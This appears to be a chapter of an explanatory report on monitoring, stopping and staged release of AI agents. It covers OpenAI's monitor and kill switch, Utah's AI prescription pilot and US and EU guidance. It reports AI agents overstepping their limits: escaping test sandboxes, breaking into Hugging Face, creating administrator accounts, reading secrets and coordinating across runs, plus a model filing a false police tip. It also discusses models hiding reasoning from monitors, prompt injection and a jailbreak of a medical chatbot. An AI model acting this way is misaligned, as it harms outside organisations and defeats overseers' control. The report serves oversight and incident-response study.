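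The monitor checks the agent's whole trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue.

Rereading the whole trajectory after every step gets expensive, just as an agent's own long loops do. In a 1,000-step session, the monitor would read about 500,000 steps, counting repeats. Checking every 50 steps would cut that to 10,500, but up to 50 actions could take effect between checks. OpenAI doesn't say how often its monitor runs these checks.

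Leaving the decision to the user is also a weakness, because the user wants the task finished and may approve out of habit, as with Claude Code's prompts.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the harmful actions and that everything they missed was of low severity. It gives no detection rate, number of cases or false-alarm rate. A small test is also weak evidence, because even if the monitor had missed nothing serious in 20 replays, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%.

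OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay, partly because its output is random and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The replayed cases also came from known incidents, so they don't show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

Some of the low-severity ratings are debatable. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. An FMEA team would normally rate what the command could have done, which might still be minor if the machine held only the agent's own work. In another miss, the model logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees.

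After the replay, OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test of response

That record covered only the sessions where the safeguards were running. In July, agents taking a test of hacking skills at OpenAI reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it explained that it had left its deployment safeguards off during the test to measure what the models could do without them.

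The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, in which Dubach relays Hugging Face's timeline.

| Date (UTC) | Phase | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Detection | A security tool raises an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network |
| 27 June | Decision | On-call staff trace the scanning to the hacking test and advise that the run can continue |
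| 5–6 July | Detection, stopping and repair | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of a shared server; they take it offline and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Decision | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Failure | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Failure | Agents obtain data from Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Stopping | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
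| 19 July, 12:03 | Detection | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Stopping | OpenAI staff begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | Decision | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and blocks the test entirely |
| From 20 July | Repair | Staff remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and rebuild the affected systems |
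| 23–29 July | Stopping | OpenAI shuts down the family of research models involved |

OpenAI's alert came eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet, and six days after Hugging Face had stopped them. The security tool had detected agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the alert did not concern Hugging Face.

OpenAI found out about the rest largely by accident. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data. Three days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them, which was how OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

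The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in. Staff correctly traced the scanning to a test, which seems to have reassured them. On 5 and 6 July they fixed the server, but the people in charge of incident response didn't realize that agents in separate runs were exchanging messages through it. The tests resumed the next day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

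OpenAI began stopping runs five hours and 34 minutes after the July alert. It doesn't say when staff decided to do so, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time they spent deciding and how much working out how to stop the runs. During the delay, at 14:43, the agents began reading stored secrets, 956 in all, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

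Stopping everything took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the model family was shut down, but OpenAI later found another version still in light use and shut it down on 29 July. To stop its agents quickly, a company needs a complete list of what is running.

Most of this account of the response comes from OpenAI alone. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI commissioned two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore does not cover the June decision or the response on 19 July.

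### Two limits of 30 minutes

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out the new monitoring rules. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

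Under the second limit, a run stops unless somebody can show that it is safe, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. The new rule is sensible when a pause costs far less than a missed incident. If a pause wastes $50,000 of computing time and would prevent $5 million of harm, then by the break-even rule for confidence gates, the team should pause once the chance of a real incident exceeds 1%. Few people could honestly estimate a lower chance after failing to explain an alert for half an hour.

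The rule depends on what counts as a false alarm. In June the alert was accurate, but staff had an innocent-sounding explanation for it. Under the new rule, a tired responder could still write "it's only the test" and clear the alert. OpenAI is working on severity levels that would list behaviour responders must escalate whatever its cause, such as trying to cross a boundary or coordinating with agents in other runs.

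On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. It would not have helped Hugging Face, because the intruders there had left long before. The first 30-minute limit also wouldn't have helped if the monitoring had flagged nothing, since it starts only when something is flagged.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since agents had been online for about three days by then. But OpenAI improved the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and it gives no false-alarm rate for the settings that would have caught the agents. A page would also have helped only if it got a better response than the June alert did.

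### What the monitoring reads and what it costs

In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's tool calls, reasoning and full sequence of actions.

The monitor's reliance on written reasoning is a risk, because a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it acts, doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in that text. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, never receives the agent's explanations. Reading the reasoning would have helped with the disguised token, because the model had written down its plan, but an agent that had learned to hide its plans would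 be harder to catch.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing that models use to produce output. The extra cost of a two-stage system is

overhead = a + f × b

where a is the cost of the detectors, f the share of activity they pass on, and b the cost of investigating that activity, with both costs measured against the computing it originally used. As an illustration, if a is 5%, f is 5% and b is 3, the overhead is 20%. If false flags double f, the overhead rises to 35%. A lower false-alarm rate in the first stage therefore saves computing as well as staff time.

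The 20% applies only to monitored inference. If that made up 30% of a company's computing, monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI did not disclose the actual share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, though a spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring.

Coverage figures also depend on which agents are counted. IT Brief UK reports the company's figure that less than 0.1% of traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents escapes monitoring. That figure excludes the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in a research test, a kind of work that OpenAI had monitored much less.

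The August rules extend monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model has tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July. For Astra, a more capable model then in development, the rules cover all use of the model with tools.

### September's failed stop and Control Room

In September an OpenAI research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. This time the monitoring detected it, and a person acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether it was supposed to. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. This was five times as long as the August rule allows for clearing an alert or pausing the activity.

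OpenAI then paused work with tools on its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

Control Room, which OpenAI announced on 9 November, is a central switch for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

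1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job's software obtains an identifier from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
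4. After a monitoring system or a person orders a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its further requests, much as an open circuit breaker rejects calls.

The check is in the inference engine because research code varies from team to team and changes often. Shutting down a job doesn't depend on the job's own code, which matters if the agent has gained control of the machine the job runs on.

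A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay exists because engines store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request with Control Room. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

At Hugging Face, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or roughly three a minute. At that average rate, agents could take one or two more actions in 35 seconds, and would have taken about 450 in the two and a half hours in September. But 35 seconds is too slow to stop a single destructive command like the PocketOS agent's deletion of its production database, which took nine seconds.

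Control Room also stops only the model. Other software in the job may keep running without new output from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If an agent has already started a script that copies files, somebody still has to stop the script and revoke its credentials.

If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers, a design called fail-closed. By mid-November it applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. Refusing everything would be a poor default for a robotaxi in an intersection, but it is reasonable in research, where a false stop mainly wastes time and computing.

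The 35 seconds shouldn't be mistaken for the whole response time, which has three parts:

response time = time to alert + time to decide + time to stop

With both August limits and Control Room, a run can continue for at most 30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds, or just over an hour, after the monitoring surfaces a problem. Making the stop instantaneous would shorten that by only 1%. In September, some of the delay came from confusion about whether to stop the run, which a faster switch doesn't resolve.

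CIOL found no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures for how often OpenAI had used it to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI could easily fill part of this gap by ordering stops on randomly chosen jobs, without warning the researchers, and recording how long each job kept receiving output afterward.

### Failures that took months to find

Other incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for much longer. Late on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

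Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. It ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable, while Anthropic said the incident had minimal real-world impact.

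The form worked normally and the model broke none of its written rules, so a monitor looking for errors or forbidden actions would have found nothing. With a daily list of every form the model submitted, a person would probably have found the tip much sooner, even by checking only a sample.

OpenAI was similarly slow to notify Australia after one of its agents gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, puts the time from breach to notification at 84 days. The 72-day figure for the police tip, often compared with this one, has a different endpoint: when Anthropic found the tip.

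| Incident | Until the developer discovered its agent's role | Until the developer told the affected party |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days | 9 days |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 81 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | – | 84 days |

The table measures reporting delays from the first outside harm, which was 11 July for Hugging Face. By this measure, the police tip and the Medicare breach took almost equally long to report. TechRadar also says Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

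Some failures came to light only in later reviews. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered more than 141,000 runs, according to Fortune (2026).

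Finding three incidents among that many runs is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. If each incident involved one run, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs along with the three incidents. Anthropic searched much more narrowly, for evidence that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. A live alert for the same evidence could have found such cases the day they happened.

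Organisations can also lose evidence if they learn of a breach late. TechRadar's author notes that companies often keep security logs for 90 days, so an organisation that hears about a breach after 84 days has six days left to save its records. In their October guidance on incident response, US agencies tell AI developers to notify affected organisations, but those organisations still need their own logs to find out what the agent did.

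## Prescription renewal in Utah: staged release and periodic reassessment

People catch an agent's mistakes sooner if they check all of its work at first and relax the checks only as evidence builds up. Utah is using this kind of staged release for an AI system that renews patients' prescriptions, made by the New York company Doctronic. State officials waived the requirements that would have prevented the system from doing this. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the national regulator of drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

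### How a renewal works

The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. A patient can ask for another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. The request then goes through five steps:

1. The patient verifies their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
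2. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.
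5. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy with a label identifying it as AI-generated. The pharmacist can still refer it to a physician.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The system must also escalate when information conflicts or when a case exceeds a preset level of complexity. That level works like a confidence threshold, but the agreement doesn't specify it.

The original list had 192 drugs, from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances and injections, and the system can't start a new drug or change a dose.

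Physician review decreases over three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every decision before a renewal reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients in total.

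### What 250 clean cases can establish

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that n independent cases contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 250 cases without a serious error, the serious error rate could still be about 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000 renewals. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, physicians would need 2,995 cases without a serious error, more than twice as many as the first two phases provide. A single serious error would raise that number to about 4,700.

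| Reviewed cases, no serious error | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35% | 97% | 99% |
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% | 29% | 78% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Almost none | 5% |

The first row is there because a drug class may account for few of the first 250 renewals. Five of the 192 drugs are in the agreement's class for preventing blood clots. If patients requested every drug equally often, those five would account for six or seven of the first 250 renewals, and seven renewals without an error would be almost no evidence that the system renews blood thinners safely. If 250 renewals were reviewed in each class, as Becker's described it, the 1.2% bound would apply to blood thinners too.

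Repeat requests weaken the evidence further. Ten renewals for one patient provide less evidence than renewals for ten different patients, because an illness the one patient forgot to mention affects all ten.

The acceptable bound depends on the harm. A newer Utah pilot, from Nolla Health, prescribes eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions in advance for only the first 100 patients. That leaves a bound of 3%, which seems tolerable when the most likely harm is dry or peeling skin, but would be far too high for a drug that can cause bleeding in the brain.

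The third phase also delays the discovery of new problems. If physicians review a random 5% of renewals, an average of 20 errors occur by the time they catch the first. If they review 10%, the average is 10. These averages don't depend on how common errors are, although rare errors take longer to accumulate. Reviewing every blood-thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals would be a better use of the same hours.

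### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises results that Utah published in May. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

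A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. This figure favors the system because the second review apparently covered only disputed renewals, and a second physician might also have questioned some that the first approved.

These percentages imply that 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, about 22 of which would satisfy neither physician. In phase one a physician can hold those back, but in phase two they would reach the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. Most may be harmless. Doctronic rated the disagreements in its early reports between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported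 a serious safety incident by then.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The published summaries give percentages without the number of cases, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other, but gives no figures for either rate. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

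The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If a patient doesn't mention a new kidney problem, neither the system nor the physician will know about it, and they will agree on the wrong answer. A fairer test would give physicians the patient's full medical record and see how often their decisions changed.

After seven months the pilot was still in phase one. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it, or the state wanted more evidence than the agreement's minimum. The agreement lists several benchmarks, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing threshold for any of them.

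Accounts of the next phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare says 10% of cases are checked, but the agreement requires every decision to be reviewed for 1,000 patients. If each patient has one renewal, a 10% check would add only 100 reviewed cases, and the bound after two clean phases would be about 0.9% instead of 0.24%.

### Objections and the state's reassessment

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It objected on clinical grounds that every refill requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who refill without one may stay on outdated treatment for years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or rash that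 the drug may or may not have caused.

The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it failed to meet safety benchmarks. That answers the board's objection well for phase one, but the objection applies mainly to the later phases. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence supports them.

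Security testers at Mindgard reported that manipulative prompts could make Doctronic's chatbot produce unsafe medical text. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that this text can't authorise a prescription and that the pilot excludes controlled drugs. His reply is convincing for controlled drugs, because the state says hard stops prevent the system from dispensing them, but less so for drugs on the list, which a patient might obtain by giving false answers. The state concluded only that harm to "typical users" was unlikely.

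On 6 May, the state reassessed the pilot in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It proposed new conditions for the riskier drugs:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and similar drugs | Remove from the list |
| Three drugs that prevent blood clots | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and escalate any "yes"; physician visit at about day 90 |
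| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | Blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

These changes responded to concerns that members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public, not to a reported injury. Several Utah clinicians had reviewed the drug list before launch and removed some drugs, but flecainide stayed on it. Ranking the list by severity first, as in the failure-mode worksheet, would probably have drawn more attention to flecainide.

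The office also decided that Doctronic should recommend, but not require, that patients give access to their health record or have a free video appointment, and should record the reason if they decline. Requiring access to records would exclude many people who have no regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records, and running out of medicine also harms patients.

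These are serious reasons. The office also argued that records would add little because the list already excludes drugs that need routine lab tests. But the same memorandum proposes lab tests for several listed drugs and names kidney function as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug also on the list. The office concedes that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, the kind the pilot covers.

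It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause disclaiming malpractice liability. The later slides list clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug among the changes, but HealthDay reports that the state dropped two.

### What an independent check can find

Doctronic's proposal to the state cited a study in which its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions. Independent tests can find much worse performance than a developer reported, as happened with an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

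Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, built the sepsis alert, which hundreds of US hospitals had. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it in 76–83% of pairs. The paper found that it did so in 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

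At the alert threshold studied, the model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases (33%). It raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients it caught, and only 183 of those 843 had gone without timely antibiotics.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when only the scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis were used. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that staff were already worried, such as the tests they ordered. The Utah results could have a related weakness if the physicians' agreement with the system reflects information that both they and the system have.

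Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news outlet STAT.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested for bias. In 2024, about four in five hospitals reported some evaluation after installation, according to the federal health IT office. That is an improvement, but the figure doesn't distinguish hospitals that checked once from those that check every month.

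### When to check again

A clean record applies to one version of a system, used by one group of patients. These events should prompt a new assessment:

| Trigger | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Doctronic adjusts the system to escalate less | Past cases where the decision changes, then new cases before release |
| New tool or data source | The system starts reading health records | Cases with missing, outdated or conflicting records |
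| Changed population | The pilot adds a drug or expands to another state | The first cases from the new group, before release |
| Incident | A patient bleeds after renewing a blood thinner | All recent renewals of that drug |
| Date | Six months since the last full review | A new random sample, with extra cases for risky drugs |

Rerunning stored cases reduces how much physicians have to review for each new version. If a new version reaches a different decision in 25 of 1,250 past cases, a physician can concentrate on those 25. But the new version may also ask different questions and get different answers, which stored conversations can't show, so some new cases still need review before release, as in phase one.

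Utah's agreement has no rule that restarts the count of 250 patients after an update, even though Doctronic promises in its proposal to update the tool regularly and use clinical outcomes in training. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, has warned that vendors may significantly change a tool after approval with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

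A change in the patient population can affect a system even if nobody has modified it. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the number of patients in 24 US hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts from the Epic sepsis model rose by 43%, according to a 2021 study that Wong also led. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Counting alerts per patient would have revealed this within days.

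Incidents are a less dependable trigger for reassessment. Doctronic has to report an adverse outcome only if it learns of it, and a patient who bleeds may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the pilot. A fixed date is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

### Approving changes in advance

If every update needed a full new review, companies would put off improvements, including safety fixes. The FDA's predetermined change control plan is one way around this. Congress authorised these plans for medical devices in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. A company submits the plan along with the device, in three parts:

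1. A description of the changes it intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the pass marks and the way it will inform users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how it will control those risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application if they pass the tests. The company generally needs a new application to release a listed change that fails the tests, or to make a change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

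Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians judged 31% of escalations overcautious. Under such a plan, Doctronic would first have to state how far it intended to lower the escalation rate. The protocol could require a test on 3,000 past cases for which physicians had full records, and permit the change only if the new version approved no renewal that they considered seriously unsafe. If the test found no such approvals, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 0.1% on their rate in similar cases.

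The plan covers only changes that the company can foresee and describe, such as an adjusted threshold. It is harder to apply when a system runs on another company's language model, because the supplier may replace that model with one that behaves differently in ways the company did not foresee. The safest response is to keep using the old version until the new one has passed the tests, if the supplier allows it.

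Utah has tightened the release process in its newer pilots. August AI, which also renews prescriptions, needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay. A doctor chosen by the medical board oversees Nolla's physician reviews. The October announcement also included outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

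## What official frameworks require, and the evidence that they work

Doctronic needed Utah's permission to renew prescriptions, so the state could attach conditions. Most companies can deploy an agent without permission. Their duties come from general laws and official guidance, most of it voluntary, and they usually have to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

### Four documents compared

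The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (which includes assigning responsibility), map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it will have someone who can switch off a system that isn't performing as intended. The framework covers any kind of AI and doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept.

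Three articles of the EU's AI Act make similar measures legally binding, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to manage risks throughout the system's life and test it against thresholds chosen in advance. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person override or stop the system and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

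These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The high-risk rules normally wouldn't apply to the invoice agent or the refund agent, because paying suppliers and refunding customers aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

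Two documents from 2026 deal specifically with agents. In May, the six agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* for organisations that use agents. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for developers whose agents misbehave during training or testing. The second document's title refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

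| Document | Main duties | Binding? | How much risk is acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Govern, map, measure and manage risks | No | The organisation decides |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 72 | Manage risks, allow a person to stop the system, monitor it in use | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | The provider sets thresholds before testing |
| Six agencies' guidance | Limit permissions, decide in advance which actions need approval, deploy in phases | No | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only |
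| October practices | Contain, monitor and stop agents; preserve evidence; tell those affected | No | Senior leaders must be satisfied |

If a rule only requires a stop button, a company could comply with one that takes two hours to work. California's robotaxi rules are easier to check because an inspector can measure whether a company answered first responders within 30 seconds. No single time limit would suit every agent, but a framework could require each company to state its own stopping time and demonstrate it in a drill.

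### The October practices, from preparation to reporting

The ten practices fall into five stages, which a legal analysis in the National Law Review summarises. In the preparation stage (practices 1 and 2), operators should expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their restrictions. They should give an agent access only to what its task needs, run it on infrastructure they discard after one use, and send its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. They should also look for ways an agent could survive shutdown, such as code that restarts it or a copy of the model on another machine. Staff need severity scores and drills, and senior leaders must accept the risk before a run starts.

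Operators should also test their own controls by attacking them before relying on them. Under the guidance, they may use AI for these attacks only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The limit is sensible because the Hugging Face break-in began as a test of hacking skills.

Detection (practices 3 and 4) requires a defined boundary for each agent. Operators then monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. They can also plant canaries, such as a fake password file. Harmless runs would rarely touch such a file, so a canary should raise far fewer false alarms than a monitor that judges every action. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs. The agencies also warn that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor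 that reads it, a real risk when the monitor is itself a language model.

During the response (practices 5 and 6), operators automatically stop the affected run and pause similar agents. They revoke any credentials the agents used and rebuild the systems the agents reached. The agencies want written shutdown policies that also cover monitors that fail or have been tampered with. Such a policy might have helped OpenAI in September, when staff weren't sure whether a run was supposed to stop.

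The evidence to keep includes rejected tool calls, so that the record shows what an agent tried to do as well as what it did. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because related models may make the same mistakes.

Recovery (practice 7) means proving that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts the agents. Operators should also show that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it, although replays have the limits that OpenAI described. Recovery also shouldn't make future misbehaviour harder to detect. If developers penalise a model in training every time a monitor catches it, the model may learn to evade the monitor.

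Practices 8 to 10 cover reporting. Developers should notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if it wasn't the final target, and give those organisations' responders timelines and transcripts. They should also meet their legal reporting duties, send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. That wording leaves developers a lot of discretion, whereas a Senate bill would give large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon 72 hours to report a security incident.

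### Why prompt injection doesn't count

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

If the bank's payment tool fails and the invoice agent uses a company card that nobody gave it, that is a control incident. But suppose the agent pays a fraudster because a forged invoice contained hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. This doesn't count as a control incident, because someone told the agent to pay.

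The exclusion exists because US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The remedies also differ. A company can respond to a prompt injection by filtering what the agent reads, but that won't help if the agent exceeded its instructions on its own.

The distinction is harder to apply during an incident. Responders may not know for weeks whether an attacker was involved, so they should stop the agent first and classify the incident later. Some instructions also come from neither side. For example, benchmark rules led OpenAI's model to post its results on GitHub, and under the definition that post was uninstructed.

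The Mitiga executive who wrote about slow notifications in TechRadar also argues that the practices serve outside victims badly. Four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. The practices mainly cover organisations that train or test advanced agents, and none of the affected organisations was doing either. The listed monitoring layers leave out identity systems, the logins and access tokens through which a company would see somebody else's agent at work. A developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to find and cancel its own.

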